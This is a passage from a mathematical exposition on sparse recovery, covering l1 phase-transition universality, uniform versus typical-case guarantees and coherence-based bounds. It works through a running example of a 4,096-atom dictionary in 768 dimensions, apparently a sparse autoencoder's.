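Bayati, Lelarge and Montanari (2015), in *Universality in Polytope Phase Transitions and Message Passing Algorithms*, proved that the Gaussian threshold also holds for a broad class of matrices with independent entries. The entries must have mean zero, equal variance and subgaussian tails with a common scale, but need not have the same distribution. Each entry must also include some independent Gaussian noise, which can be arbitrarily weak. Under these conditions, as d and n grow in proportion, the share of the cross-polytope's faces that survive projection changes from nearly all below the threshold to nearly none above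 it.

The proof goes through approximate message passing, the algorithm that has the same threshold as l1 minimization. If the entries of A have variance 1/d, each step computes

x_{t+1} = η(x_t + Aᵀz_t), where z_t = y − Ax_t + b_t z_{t−1}.

Here η is soft thresholding and z_t is the part of the signal that the current code x_t doesn't yet explain, plus a correction. The correction b_t z_{t−1} is needed because every step uses the same matrix, so errors from different steps become correlated. It cancels these correlations to leading order. The vector x_t + Aᵀz_t then behaves like the true code plus independent Gaussian noise, whose variance σ_t² follows a simple recursion called state evolution:

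σ²_{t+1} = (n/d) E[(η(X + σ_t g) − X)²].

X is a randomly chosen entry of the true code and g is a standard normal variable. Below the l1 threshold, with suitable choices of the soft threshold, the variance shrinks to zero and the algorithm recovers the code. Above the l1 threshold, the variance stops shrinking at a positive value.

This recursion depends on the matrix only through its shape d/n. To show that it also holds for non-Gaussian entries, first suppose that η is a polynomial. Every coordinate of x_t is then a sum of products of matrix entries. A product that contains some entry exactly once averages to zero, because the entries are independent with mean zero. Products that contain an entry three or more times contribute a negligible amount as the matrix grows. The remaining products contain each of their entries exactly twice, so their averages depend only on the variances. Soft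 thresholding is not a polynomial, but polynomials can approximate it.

Bayati and colleagues believe that the small Gaussian part is an artefact of their proof. *Universality laws for randomized dimension reduction, with applications* (2015) proves a theorem that doesn't require it. The theorem covers independent, symmetric entries with equal variance and a bounded moment of some order above four, so the tails can be much heavier than a Gaussian's.

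### Dictionaries with little or no randomness

Neither theorem covers sampled Fourier or Hadamard rows, whose entries depend on each other. In 2013, Monajemi, Jafarpour and colleagues removed randomness from the dictionary entirely and drew only the codes at random, in *Deterministic matrices matching the compressed sensing phase transitions of Gaussian random matrices*. They tested spikes joined with sinusoids, and several dictionaries from coding theory and number theory whose atoms all overlap about equally. The success rates again changed at the Gaussian threshold.

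A theorem by Dudeja, Sen and Lu (2022), in *Spectral Universality of Regularized Linear Regression with Nearly Deterministic Sensing Matrices*, explains part of this. They start from a fixed matrix J and flip the sign of each column at random. In the running example, this takes 4,096 coin tosses, whereas a Gaussian dictionary takes about 3.1 million random numbers. The matrix J has to meet two conditions:

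- Its largest singular value stays bounded as n grows, and the distribution of its squared singular values converges.
- For every fixed power p, the matrix (JᵀJ)^p is nearly a multiple of the identity, with no entry off by more than about 1/√n.

The second condition formalizes the idea that the singular vectors point in no special direction. It simplifies for a tight frame, a dictionary whose d nonzero singular values are all equal. Every power of JᵀJ is then a multiple of JᵀJ itself, so the condition holds if the atoms have equal length and a coherence of order 1/√d, up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of n.

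One example is the dictionary made up of the 1,024 coordinate vectors and the 1,024 normalised columns of a Hadamard matrix. As with spikes and sinusoids, the coherence rule gives a guarantee only up to 16 atoms. But the same low coherence also puts the dictionary in a class that has a random counterpart, and the l1 threshold for that counterpart is about 394 atoms.

Flipping the signs of both an atom and its weight leaves the signal unchanged, so if the weights already have random signs, the theorem applies to J itself, without randomizing the signs of its atoms.

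Dudeja and colleagues study proximal gradient descent, which estimates a code from a signal by alternating a gradient step on the squared error with soft thresholding. They prove that the typical errors for two matrices in the same class agree after any fixed number of steps. To extend this to the final estimate, they need either n ≤ d or a strongly convex penalty, such as the sum of absolute values plus a small multiple of the sum of squares. Plain l1 minimization with more atoms than dimensions satisfies neither condition, so the theorem does not prove that its threshold is universal. In simulations with about two million atoms and a squared penalty a thousand times weaker than the l1 penalty, the errors for signed spikes and cosines were indistinguishable from those for random rotations.

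In *On the Universality of Noiseless Linear Estimation with Respect to the Measurement Matrix*, Abbara, Baker and colleagues (2019) tested l1 recovery using a variant of message passing. Recovery followed the phase transition curve for Gaussian matrices with sampled cosine rows (n = 2,000), Hadamard rows (n = 4,096), and dictionaries whose atoms are the outputs of a one-layer neural network with random weights applied to random inputs.

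### Dominant directions

The singular values of a dictionary might seem important, since a few large ones mean that the atoms crowd into a few directions. Without noise they can be irrelevant. Abbara and colleagues write the dictionary as A = UΣV, where U and V are orthogonal matrices and Σ holds the singular values, all nonzero. Multiplying the signal by Uᵀ and then dividing each coordinate by its singular value leaves

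ỹ = Ṽx,

where Ṽ consists of the first d rows of V. Both steps are reversible, so the codes that reproduce the signal are the same as before. If V is a uniformly random rotation, independent of U and Σ, the threshold is therefore exactly the Gaussian one, however uneven the singular values are.

Donoho and Tanner's 0/1 matrices nearly fit this situation. All their atoms have a large component along the all-ones direction, and after scaling to unit length, two typical atoms have an inner product of about 0.5, so the coherence rule guarantees recovery only for one-atom codes. But removing that direction reduces the dimension by only one and leaves atoms that look like ordinary random ones, so the threshold hardly changes.

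The argument fails when there is noise, because dividing by a small singular value amplifies the noise in that direction. The accuracy of the recovered code then depends on all the singular values.

### Correlated atoms and blocks

Correlations between particular atoms can move the threshold even without noise. *Universality in Learning from Linear Measurements* (2019) considers dictionaries whose rows are independent random vectors, for which the threshold depends only on the mean and covariance of the rows. A dictionary with correlated atoms therefore has the same threshold as a Gaussian one with the same mean and covariance, which can differ from the threshold of a Gaussian dictionary with independent atoms.

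Suppose the 4,096 atoms of the running example form 2,048 near-identical pairs. If both atoms in a pair are active with opposite signs, their contributions nearly cancel, and other atoms can produce the short remaining vector with a smaller l1 norm. l1 minimization then fails, as it did for the five atoms in three dimensions. With random positions and signs, about 9% of 40-atom codes contain a pair with opposite signs, and so do about half of 107-atom codes. The threshold is therefore at most about 107, instead of 182. Nonnegative codes avoid this failure because their weights can't cancel.

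A dictionary made of separate blocks also has a lower threshold, and how much lower depends on where the active atoms are. For example, the 768 dimensions can be divided into 16 groups of 48, each with its own 256 Gaussian atoms that are zero in all other dimensions. l1 minimization then solves 16 separate problems, and it recovers the code only if it succeeds in all of them. Each block has the same ratio of atoms to dimensions as the full dictionary, so the threshold for each block is about 11 active atoms.

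A random support doesn't spread evenly over the blocks, and some blocks pass their limit early. The transition is also relatively wide in such small blocks. A normal approximation that includes both effects gives these estimates:

| Dictionary and support | Active atoms at 50% success |
| --- | --- |
| Gaussian, any support | 182 |
| 16 blocks, active atoms spread evenly | about 130 |
| 16 blocks, random support | about 95 |
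| 16 blocks, all active atoms in one block | about 11 |

If the number of blocks stays at 16 while d and n grow, the threshold for random supports returns to the Gaussian curve. If the blocks stay the same size and their number grows, the threshold falls towards zero as a fraction of d, because at least one block is almost certain to be overfull. Monajemi (2016), in *Phase transitions in deterministic compressed sensing, with application to magnetic resonance spectroscopy*, shows that some sampling schemes used in nuclear magnetic resonance are equivalent to block-diagonal matrices, and gives predictions for them at finite size.

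The threshold can also be higher than the Gaussian one, as it is for nonnegative codes in the dictionary of low-frequency sines and cosines.

### Failures below the threshold

Universality concerns success rates when the support and signs are random. In the block dictionary, l1 minimization recovers more than 99% of codes with 40 active atoms at random positions, but it almost always fails when all 40 belong to the same block.

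Exceptions also exist in dictionaries that follow the Gaussian curve closely. The dictionary of 768 random Hadamard rows has, on average, about 22 million sets of 64 linearly dependent columns whose labels form a subspace. Adding the same binary string to every label keeps the columns dependent, so each subspace gives 64 such sets, or about 1.4 billion in all. Each set gives signals with two different 32-atom codes. A random 32-atom support lies inside one of these sets with probability about 2 × 10⁻⁵³, so an experiment with random supports would almost certainly not find one. The measured threshold near 182 is correct as an average, but it does not establish whether l1 minimization recovers the codes on a particular set of 32 atoms.

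## Guarantees for all signals at once and for one signal at a time

Two different theorems both fit the summary "l1 minimization recovers k-sparse codes with high probability". Written out in full, they are:

- Uniform: with probability at least 1 − η over the draw of A, l1 minimization recovers every k-sparse code.
- Non-uniform: for every k-sparse code, l1 minimization recovers that code with probability at least 1 − η over the draw of A.

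The uniform theorem implies the non-uniform one, but the converse fails. The uniform theorem has a single set of bad dictionaries, with probability at most η, that contains every dictionary that fails for any code. In the non-uniform theorem, the set of bad dictionaries depends on the code, and the union of these sets over all codes can include every dictionary.

As an extreme example, any fixed 500-atom code in 768 dimensions is unique with probability one over a Gaussian dictionary, but no dictionary makes all such codes unique, because 500 is more than half of 768. Similarly, each of an octahedron's 12 edges remains an edge after a random projection to the plane with probability 0.39, but no projection preserves more than six of them.

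### The cost of covering every signal

There are infinitely many k-sparse codes, but l1 minimization recovers either all codes with a given support and signs or none of them. That leaves N = 2^k × C(n, k) cases, where C(n, k) is the number of supports. If each case fails with probability at most p, then by the union bound, the probability that at least one case fails is at most Np. A uniform guarantee therefore holds with high probability if p is well below 1/N.

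For Gaussian dictionaries, the angle formula of the polytope argument gives p. In the running example, with 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, the estimates are:

| Active atoms k | Supports and signs, N | Chance p that a given case fails | Expected number of failing cases, Np |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 3 × 10¹⁰⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴² | 10⁻³³ |
| 45 | 10¹²⁰ | 10⁻¹²⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 46 | 10¹²² | 10⁻¹²² | about 1 |
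| 100 | 7 × 10²³² | 6 × 10⁻³² | 4 × 10²⁰¹ |
| 150 | 10³²³ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10³¹⁸ |

With a Gaussian dictionary of this size, l1 minimization almost certainly recovers every code with up to 45 active atoms. With 100 active atoms, the probability of failing to recover a given code is still below 10⁻³⁰, but the union bound no longer guarantees recovery of every such code at once.

### The strong threshold

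The strong threshold is the largest k/d at which l1 minimization recovers every k-sparse code with probability tending to one as the dimensions grow. In the polytope picture, this means that every face survives. The weak threshold, about 182 atoms in the running example, is the corresponding limit when only almost every face must survive.

Stojnic (2013), in *Lifting ℓ1-optimization strong and sectional thresholds*, also studies a case in between, where the support is fixed before the draw but recovery must work for all signs on it. At d/n = 1/2, the values are:

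| Fixed before the dictionary is drawn | Must hold for | Threshold for k/d |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support and signs (weak) | one case | 0.3848 |
| Support (sectional) | all signs on that support | at least 0.209 |
| Nothing (strong) | all supports and signs | at least 0.0894 |

The first and last values are from Donoho and Tanner, and both can be checked. The weak value solves the threshold formula with τ ≈ 0.88. At k = 0.0894d, the number of cases grows like exp(0.427d), and by the angle formula the chance that a given case fails shrinks at the same rate.

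The gap narrows somewhat when n is much larger than d. Donoho and Tanner show that in this regime 2e log(n/d) dimensions per active atom are enough for all codes, which is e ≈ 2.7 times the 2 log(n/d) that typical codes need. The approximation for all codes becomes accurate only very slowly as n/d grows.

The strong value is only a lower bound because it comes from an average. Above 0.0894, the expected number of lost faces grows without limit, but a few dictionaries that lose enormous numbers of faces could cause this even if a typical dictionary loses none. In the running example, the true limit for a typical Gaussian dictionary therefore lies between 45 and about 182.

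In 2013, Amelunxen and colleagues called it an open question whether a sharp strong threshold exists when k grows in proportion to n, and where it would be. Experiments can't settle this, since nobody can test every face. Stojnic improved the lower bounds that year but attributed the lack of exact answers to the problem's combinatorial nature. *A Rice method proof of the Null-Space Property over the Grassmannian* (2014) gave lower and upper bounds on the threshold. No proof of its exact location seems to have appeared since.

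### How much restricted isometry gives away

Blanchard, Cartis and Tanner (2010), in *Compressed Sensing*, compared three proofs of the uniform guarantee for Gaussian dictionaries by converting each into a bound on k/d. Even at the most favourable ratio d/n, the proofs need at least this many dimensions per active atom:

| Proof | Dimensions per active atom |
| --- | --- |
| Restricted isometry | 317 |
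| Rudelson and Vershynin's geometric argument | 56 |
| Donoho's polytope argument | 5.9 |

The three proofs have the same conclusion about the same dictionaries, so the factor of more than 50 between the first and the last comes entirely from the method of proof. In the running example, restricted isometry with Cai and Zhang's later threshold guarantees k = 2, Rudelson and Vershynin's condition gives about 11, and the polytope argument gives 45.

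Most of the gap comes from the recovery theorem, whose condition is sufficient but far from necessary, so better estimates of the restricted isometry constants would not close it. Blanchard and colleagues searched numerically for the worst sets of atoms and found that their upper bounds on the constants were less than twice the observed values. Using the observed values in the theorem raised the certified k by a factor of at most 2.5. But restricted isometry also gives guarantees under noise and for many other recovery algorithms.

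### A certificate for one signal

One can prove a non-uniform guarantee without restricted isometry by constructing a dual certificate. For a code x, this is a vector w in the signal space whose inner product with each active atom equals the sign of that atom's weight, and whose inner product with every other atom is strictly between −1 and 1. The polytope argument used the same vector, with the signs built into the atoms. If w exists and x encodes the signal y, the absolute values of the weights in any code for the same signal y sum to at least ⟨w, y⟩. The code x reaches this minimum, and if the active atoms are linearly independent, no other code does.

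With the three atoms at 120 degrees, some codes have a certificate and others do not. The atoms sum to zero, so their inner products with any w also sum to zero. For the code a₁ − a₂, the inner products with a₁ and a₂ must be 1 and −1, so the inner product with a₃ is 0 and w is a certificate. For a₁ + a₂, both must be 1, so the inner product with a₃ is −2 and no certificate exists.

The simplest candidate is the shortest w with the right inner products on S. For Gaussian atoms, its squared length is about k/(1 − k/d). The inactive atoms are independent of w, so their inner products with it are Gaussian with variance about k/(d − k). In the running example with k = 40, the standard deviation is 0.23, and a given inactive atom's inner product exceeds 1 in size with probability 2 × 10⁻⁵. These probabilities sum to 0.08 over the 4,056 inactive atoms, so w is a certificate at least 92% of the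 time.

This calculation covers 4,056 inequalities instead of 3 × 10¹⁰⁸ supports and signs, and it requires d to be only about 2k log n. *Nonuniform Sparse Recovery with Subgaussian Matrices* (2010) proves a bound of this kind with explicit constants, which guarantees 99% success for a fixed code in the running example up to k = 21. The actual failure probability at k = 40 is much smaller than 8% because another w usually works when the shortest w fails.

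### Recovery without restricted isometry

Candès and Plan (2010), in *A Probabilistic and RIPless Theory of Compressed Sensing*, extend the method to dictionaries whose rows are independent draws from one distribution. Before scaling, the entries of a row must have variance one and be uncorrelated, and their squares must stay below some bound B. Any fixed k-sparse code is then the unique l1 solution with high probability if d is at least a constant times

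B k log n.

For randomly sampled rows of a Fourier or Hadamard matrix, B = 1, so order k log n rows are enough for one code. The best restricted isometry bound for these matrices, from Burstein and colleagues, is of order k log(2k) log(2en/k), which is larger by a factor of about log k. For Hadamard rows, the lower bound of Błasiok and colleagues shows that a uniform guarantee needs this factor over a wide range of k. Covering all codes at once instead of one code changes the growth rate here, while for Gaussian dictionaries it mainly changes the constant.

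The shortest w is hard to analyse when the entries of a row depend on each other. Candès and Plan build w in steps, using the golfing scheme, which David Gross introduced for recovering low-rank matrices. They split the rows into about ½ log₂ k + 2 independent batches. The first batch gives a w whose inner products with the active atoms roughly match the signs, and each later batch corrects part of the remaining error. Since that error doesn't depend on the new batch, a concentration bound for a single fixed vector is enough at every step, and the error at least halves each time.

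The result is only an approximate certificate. Its inner products with the active atoms differ from the signs of their coefficients by a vector of length at most 1/4, and its inner products with the inactive atoms are at most 1/4 in absolute value. Candès and Plan prove that this still guarantees uniqueness if the active atoms are far from linearly dependent and no inactive atom overlaps too strongly with them as a group.

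Each of these conditions concerns a single support. Candès and Plan point out that stable recovery of every signal requires every set of k atoms to be far from linearly dependent, which is essentially restricted isometry. For one noisy signal, it is enough that the active atoms stay far from linearly dependent when any small group of other atoms is added to them.

*RIPless compressed sensing from anisotropic measurements* (2012) drops the requirement that entries of a row be uncorrelated, but the number of dimensions it requires includes a factor that measures how uneven the distribution is. This setting is closer to that of learned atoms, which may share common directions. But the theorem's constant is 18,044. For k = 40 and n = 4,096, the theorem requires at least six million dimensions even for a 63% chance of success, so it is useful only for describing how the required number grows.

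### Which guarantee an analyst needs

An analyst studying a network applies one dictionary to millions of inputs. If someone who knows the dictionary can choose the inputs, only a uniform guarantee helps. Donoho and Tanner discuss the same situation in error correction, where a "malicious opponent" picks the positions and sizes of the errors. Below the strong threshold, l1 minimization corrects the errors whichever positions and sizes the opponent picks.

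In the dictionary of 768 random Hadamard rows, random inputs would almost never use one of the dependent sets of 64 atoms, but an opponent can search for such a set and use it every time.

A small failure rate may be acceptable if nobody chooses inputs to cause failures. *Analysis of Regularized LS Reconstruction and Random Matrix Ensembles in Compressed Sensing* (2013) calls worst-case results "often very pessimistic and loose" for describing typical performance. A non-uniform guarantee carries over to a fixed dictionary, provided the codes are independent of it. If every code fails with probability at most p over the random draw of the dictionary, the share of failing codes averages at most p, and that share exceeds √p in at most a fraction √p of dictionaries. For k = 100 in the running example, √p is below 10⁻¹⁵.

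Small rates still add up. With a failure rate η and M inputs, the expected number of failures is ηM, and the chance of at least one is at most ηM:

| Failure rate η | Inputs M | Expected failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁶ | 1,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁹ | 1,000 |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁹ | 0.01 |

A 99% chance of no failure in a billion inputs requires a failure rate of at most 10⁻¹¹. By the angle formula, a Gaussian dictionary of the running example's size achieves this up to about k = 130. That is well below k = 182, where half of all codes fail, but almost three times k = 45, which has a uniform guarantee.

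The general theorem of Amelunxen and colleagues can't certify such a rate, because its safety margin grows as η shrinks and reaches the full 768 dimensions when η is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. *Gaussian Phase Transitions and Conic Intrinsic Volumes* (2014) proves that the success probability near the threshold follows a normal curve, but only up to an additive error that can be far larger than 10⁻¹¹.

The expected number of failures also does not show how they are distributed. Whether l1 minimization succeeds depends only on the support and signs, so if it fails on one combination of features, it fails on every input with that combination. A failure rate of one in a million over a billion inputs could mean a thousand unrelated failures, or one combination that occurs a thousand times. In the second case, the analyst would misread every input with that combination, and a spot check of a few thousand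 random inputs would probably miss the problem.

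## Random supports in a fixed dictionary

When the dictionary is already built or trained, "typical case" can refer only to the signals. Joel Tropp proved the main random-support guarantees for this setting. They depend on the dictionary's coherence and its largest singular value, both of which are easy to compute.

### Spikes and sinusoids

In the dictionary of 1,024 spikes and 1,024 sinusoids, 32 evenly spaced spikes add up to the same signal as 32 sinusoids. *On the Linear Independence of Spikes and Sines* (Tropp, 2007) surveys results on how rare such coincidences are.

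The spikes are orthogonal to each other, and so are the sinusoids, but every spike has an inner product of size 1/√d with every sinusoid. For s spikes and t sinusoids, let F be the matrix of inner products between the two groups, and let ‖F‖ be its largest singular value. The smallest and largest eigenvalues of the atoms' Gram matrix are 1 − ‖F‖ and 1 + ‖F‖, so the atoms are linearly independent exactly when ‖F‖ is below 1. Since ‖F‖² is at most the sum of the squared entries of F, which is st/d, any set with st below d is independent. The 32 spikes and 32 sinusoids are dependent and have st = 1,024 = d, the smallest product at which dependence is possible.

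This collision exists because 32 divides 1,024. Terence Tao proved that when d is prime, any set of up to d spikes and sinusoids is linearly independent. Shortening the signals to 1,021 coordinates, a prime number, would therefore make every code with up to 510 atoms unique. But Tao's proof gives no lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue, and Tropp expects some sets to be nearly dependent.

For general d, the number of atoms that we can safely combine depends on which of the two sets is random:

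| Spikes | Sinusoids | Condition for independence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any set | Any set | st below d |
| Any fixed set | Random set | s + t below a constant times d/√(log d) |
| All sets at once | One random set of up to d/3 | s below a constant times d/log⁵d |
| Random set | Random set | s + t below a constant times d |

The last three rows hold with high probability. Candès and Romberg proved the second, with an explicit constant that allows 76 atoms in total at d = 1,024, compared with a limit of 63 for arbitrary sets.

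Tropp proved the result in the last row. The failure probability is below exp(−d^(1/2−ε)) for any fixed ε > 0 once d is large enough. It can't be much smaller, because there are only about exp(√d log d) ways to choose 2√d spikes and sinusoids, and at least one of them gives the collision of evenly spaced spikes. The theorem's constant is too small to be useful at d = 1,024. But if a random rotation replaced the Fourier transform, ‖F‖² would be only about 0.5 for 150 atoms of each kind, according to random matrix theory.

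### Random sets of atoms in any dictionary

The deviation of a set of atoms is the largest distance between 1 and an eigenvalue of the set's Gram matrix. The restricted isometry constant δ_k is the largest deviation of any set of k atoms. In *Random Subdictionaries and Coherence Conditions for Sparse Signal Recovery*, Barg, Mazumdar and Wang (2013) use a weaker property, statistical restricted isometry, which requires a small deviation only for most sets of k atoms. Some papers use the same name for an even weaker requirement, that the dictionary nearly preserves the length of most k-sparse vectors. Barg and colleagues point out that this weaker requirement is not enough for sparse recovery.

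Tropp (2008), in *Norms of random submatrices and sparse approximation*, shows that if each atom enters the set independently with probability k/n, the average deviation is at most a constant times

μ log n + √(k‖A‖² log n / n),

where ‖A‖ is the largest singular value of the dictionary. The squares of the d singular values sum to n, so ‖A‖² is at least n/d. When it equals n/d, the dictionary is a tight frame and the second term is √(k log n / d). A random set of atoms is then well conditioned, meaning that its deviation is small, if μ is below a small constant divided by log n and k is below a small constant times d/log n.

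A coherence of order 1/log n is a mild requirement. At that coherence, the coherence rule guarantees uniqueness only for k up to order log n.

### Decoupling and random submatrices

The proof works with H, the Gram matrix AᵀA with its diagonal set to zero. The deviation of a set S is the norm of the block of H whose rows and columns belong to S. This block is awkward to analyse because the same random set selects both the rows and the columns.

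Decoupling removes the dependence by assigning each atom to one of two groups with a coin toss. Each pair of atoms is split between the groups half of the time, so on average the entries of H between the groups make up half of H. For at least one division, we can therefore bound H by bounding the block between the groups and doubling the result. In that block, active atoms from one group select the rows and active atoms from the other select the columns, and these two choices are independent.

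Rudelson and Vershynin proved that if we keep each column of a matrix B with probability k/n, the norm of the remaining matrix is on average at most √(k/n)‖B‖ plus a constant times √(log n) times the length of the longest remaining column. Tropp applies this once to the columns and once to the rows. The relevant columns are those of H restricted to the active rows, and their lengths are at most of order μ√(log n) + √(k/n)‖A‖. Multiplying this estimate by √(log n) gives the two terms of the bound.

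Gershgorin's theorem uses the sum of the absolute values of the inner products in a row of the block, which can reach kμ. The random submatrix bound uses the row's Euclidean length instead, which is at most √k μ. With μ = 1/√d, kμ reaches 1 at k = √d, while √k μ doesn't reach 1 until k = d. The logarithms in the random submatrix bound come from bounding the norm of a random matrix.

### Why both conditions are needed

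A dictionary made of two copies of the same orthonormal basis has ‖A‖² = 2, the minimum for n = 2d. Its coherence is 1, though, and a random set of atoms often contains both copies of a vector. With d = 768, about 41% of random 40-atom sets contain such a pair, and the share passes one half at about 46 atoms. Random supports are therefore limited to a size of order √d.

A small coherence doesn't make up for a large norm either. Suppose the atoms of the running example were random vectors in a 100-dimensional subspace. Their coherence could still be moderate, but no set of more than 100 atoms could be independent. The norm reflects this limit, because ‖A‖² is at least n/100 and k‖A‖²/n therefore reaches 1 by k = 100. A shared component has a similar effect. If every atom has an inner product of 0.2 with one direction, ‖A‖² is at least 0.04n, or 164, compared with a minimum of 5.3 for the running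 example. The Gram matrix of a typical set of 40 atoms then has an eigenvalue of at least about 1.6 from this direction alone, and this eigenvalue grows with k.

The bounds with explicit constants are very weak at this size. *On the Conditioning of Random Subdictionaries* gives constants for an earlier version of the theorem, whose main term is of order μ√(k log k). For the best conceivable dictionary of 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, these bounds can't establish that even four random atoms are linearly independent, whereas the coherence rule proves it for any 31. The theorem is still useful for showing how k grows with d and which properties of the dictionary matter. The actual deviations are much smaller than the bounds, typically about 0.5 for random atoms and k = 40.

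### Uniqueness on a well-conditioned support

Good conditioning ensures that a signal has only one code on the chosen support. To exclude codes on other supports, Tropp assumes three things:

- The smallest singular value of the active atoms is at least 1/√2, which holds if their deviation is at most 1/2.
- The coefficients have a continuous joint distribution, so they fall in any given set of zero volume with probability zero.
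- k is below μ⁻²/2.

The code is then almost surely the only one with at most k nonzero entries.

The proof adds one step to dimension counting. Let a be any atom outside the support S. Its inner products with the k active atoms each have size at most μ, so together they form a vector of length at most μ√k. The projection of a onto the span of S is at most √2 times as long as this vector, because the smallest singular value of the matrix of active atoms is at least 1/√2. The projection therefore has length at most √2 μ√k, which is below 1. Since a has length 1, it can't lie in the span of S. Any other set of at most k atoms either includes an atom outside S or is a proper subset of S, so its span can't contain the span of S. The dimension count then applies unchanged.

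In the running example, the condition k < μ⁻²/2 compares with the coherence rule as follows:

| Coherence μ | Coherence rule | k < μ⁻²/2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0325 (Welch value) | 15 | 472 |
| 0.2 (unlucky random dictionary) | 2 | 12 |

The singular value condition can be stricter. For random atoms, the smallest singular value of a typical set of k atoms is near 1 − √(k/d), which falls below 1/√2 at about k = 65. But for a dictionary with μ = 0.2, the coherence condition fails at 13 active atoms, far fewer than the SAE's 40.

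That failure comes from assuming that an outside atom has an inner product of 0.2 with every active atom. The proof needs only that no outside atom lies in the span of S, which we can check by projecting each outside atom onto that span. With random atoms and k = 40, the longest of the 4,056 projections typically has length about 0.32, far below the length of 1 it would have if the atom lay in the span. The 40-atom codes on a typical support are therefore unique for almost all coefficients, even when μ is 0.2.

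For a given dictionary, we can repeat this check on many random supports. If 10,000 of them all pass, the share of bad supports is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. Sampling can confirm a claim about most supports, although it can't confirm restricted isometry. But the sample has to come from the distribution that matters.

Even on the collision's support, almost every combination of the 32 evenly spaced spikes has a unique code, because the spikes are orthogonal and no sinusoid lies in their span. Equal weights are an exception, but coefficients drawn from a continuous distribution are all equal with probability zero.

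### The sparsity gap

A signal with a unique 40-atom code might still have a 41-atom code made of completely different atoms. *The Sparsity Gap* (Tropp, 2010) shows that codes on other atoms usually have to be much larger.

Let S be a linearly independent set of k atoms and T another set of atoms. Almost every signal from S has no code on T unless the span of T contains the span of S. In that case, S and T together span at most |T| dimensions, where |T| is the number of atoms in T. So if S and T together span more than |T| dimensions, almost every signal from S has no code on T.

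The same use of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality as in the Welch bound gives this estimate. The Gram matrix of r atoms has eigenvalues that sum to r, and their squares sum to at most r + r(r − 1)μ². The number of nonzero eigenvalues, which is the dimension of the span, is therefore at least

r/(1 + (r − 1)μ²).

If T has no atoms in common with S, this leads to the condition

k + |T| > √k/μ

for almost every signal from S that has a code on T. The corresponding worst-case bound is k + |T| > 1/μ, so restricting attention to typical coefficients gains a factor of √k. For k = 40 and μ = 0.0325, the worst-case bound doesn't restrict T at all, because 40 already exceeds 1/μ ≈ 31. The bound for typical coefficients requires at least 155 atoms in T.

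Codes that share some atoms with S can be smaller. With the same k and μ, a 60-atom code for a typical signal must include at least 36 of the original 40 atoms, and a 100-atom code must include at least 29. Tropp concludes that the gap gives "a certain degree of legitimacy" to the particular atoms in a sparse code. For atoms in general position, dimension counting gives a stronger result, since any code with fewer than d atoms must include all of S. But Tropp's bound requires only the coherence and holds even for dictionaries with small dependent sets.

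The bound is trivial at μ = 0.19 and k = 40, because √k/μ is only 33, which is less than k. A second theorem by Tropp applies to tight frames with n > 2d and coherence of order 1/log n. For most supports of up to order d/log n atoms, a code that shares no atoms with the original needs more than 1 + 2d/n times as many atoms. This factor is 1.375 at the running example's ratio of atoms to dimensions, so reproducing a typical 40-atom signal exactly would take at least 56 other atoms.

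### Random signs for l1 minimization

To prove that l1 minimization finds the code, Tropp also needs the signs of the coefficients to be random. Their sizes can be arbitrary.

The proof uses the shortest candidate for a dual certificate, which works if its inner product with every outside atom is strictly between −1 and 1. For an outside atom a, let v be the vector of weights on the active atoms that best approximates a. The inner product of a with the candidate is the sum of the entries of v, each multiplied by the corresponding sign in the code.

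On a well-conditioned support, v has length at most 2μ√k. If the signs happen to match the entries of v, the total can be √k times as large as this length, or up to 2μk, and the square-root limit returns. With independent random signs the entries mostly cancel, and the total reaches 1 in size with probability at most 2 exp(−1/(8μ²k)). Adding up these probabilities over all outside atoms gives a failure probability of at most 2η when

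k ≤ μ⁻²/(8 log(n/η)).

When μ is of order 1/√d, this result again allows k of order d/log n. But in the running example, with μ at the Welch value, it guarantees 99% success only up to k = 8, compared with 15 for the coherence rule. For dictionaries with the same n/d that meet the Welch bound, it allows a larger k than the coherence rule once d exceeds about 3,000.

Most SAEs have nonnegative weights, so the signs aren't random. Cancellation then requires the entries of v to have mixed signs, which they don't if the dictionary atoms share a common direction.

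In *Uncertainty Relations and Sparse Signal Recovery for Pairs of General Signal Sets*, Kuppinger, Durisi and Bölcskei (2011) show that only part of the support has to be random. They split the dictionary into two parts and allow any set of active atoms in one part if the active atoms in the other are random. They have to use Gershgorin's theorem for the part with arbitrary active atoms, so that part can contribute order d/log n active atoms only if its own coherence is at most of order (log n)/d, as it is for an orthonormal basis, which has coherence zero.

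One example uses d + 1 orthonormal bases in which vectors from different bases have inner products of size 1/√d. Such bases exist when d is a power of a prime. The support can combine any set of order d/log n atoms from one basis with a random set of similar size from the others. The coefficients must still be random on both parts.

### Small coefficients and noise

Barg and colleagues extend the recovery theorem to codes that are only approximately sparse. They require statistical incoherence as well as statistical restricted isometry. Statistical incoherence means that, for most supports, the squared inner products of any atom outside the support with the atoms in it have a small sum. Under these conditions, if the k largest coefficients have random positions and signs, l1 minimization recovers them with error at most a fixed multiple of σ_k(x), the sum of the absolute values of the other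 coefficients.

These properties can hold even if a few inner products are large, as long as most are small. Barg and colleagues show that a coherence μ of order (k log³n)^(−1/4) and an average squared inner product of order 1/(k log n) are enough. When k is close to d/log n, μ can be near d^(−1/4), which is much larger than the 1/√d that Tropp's recovery theorem requires.

As with the other theorems, the constants are large. In the running example with random atoms and k = 40, the sum of squared inner products would have to stay below about 0.002 to guarantee a failure probability of a few per cent, but for the worst outside atom the sum is typically about 0.10. Yet the earlier estimate for the shortest certificate gave at least 92% success in this case. That estimate used the typical size of the sum instead of its maximum. Barg and colleagues also define a weaker form of incoherence that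 takes the distribution of these sums into account.

For signals with Gaussian noise, the standard method is the Lasso, which minimizes half the squared reconstruction error plus a multiple of the sum of the absolute values of the code's entries. As Barg and colleagues explain, Candès and Plan's analysis of the Lasso allows k of order n/(‖A‖² log n), which is d/log n for a tight frame. But Candès and Plan's theorem bounds the error in the reconstructed signal Ax, not in the code x. A code can use the wrong atoms and still have a small error in Ax, as in the four-atom example, where two different codes give nearly the same signal.

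### Atoms used at unequal rates

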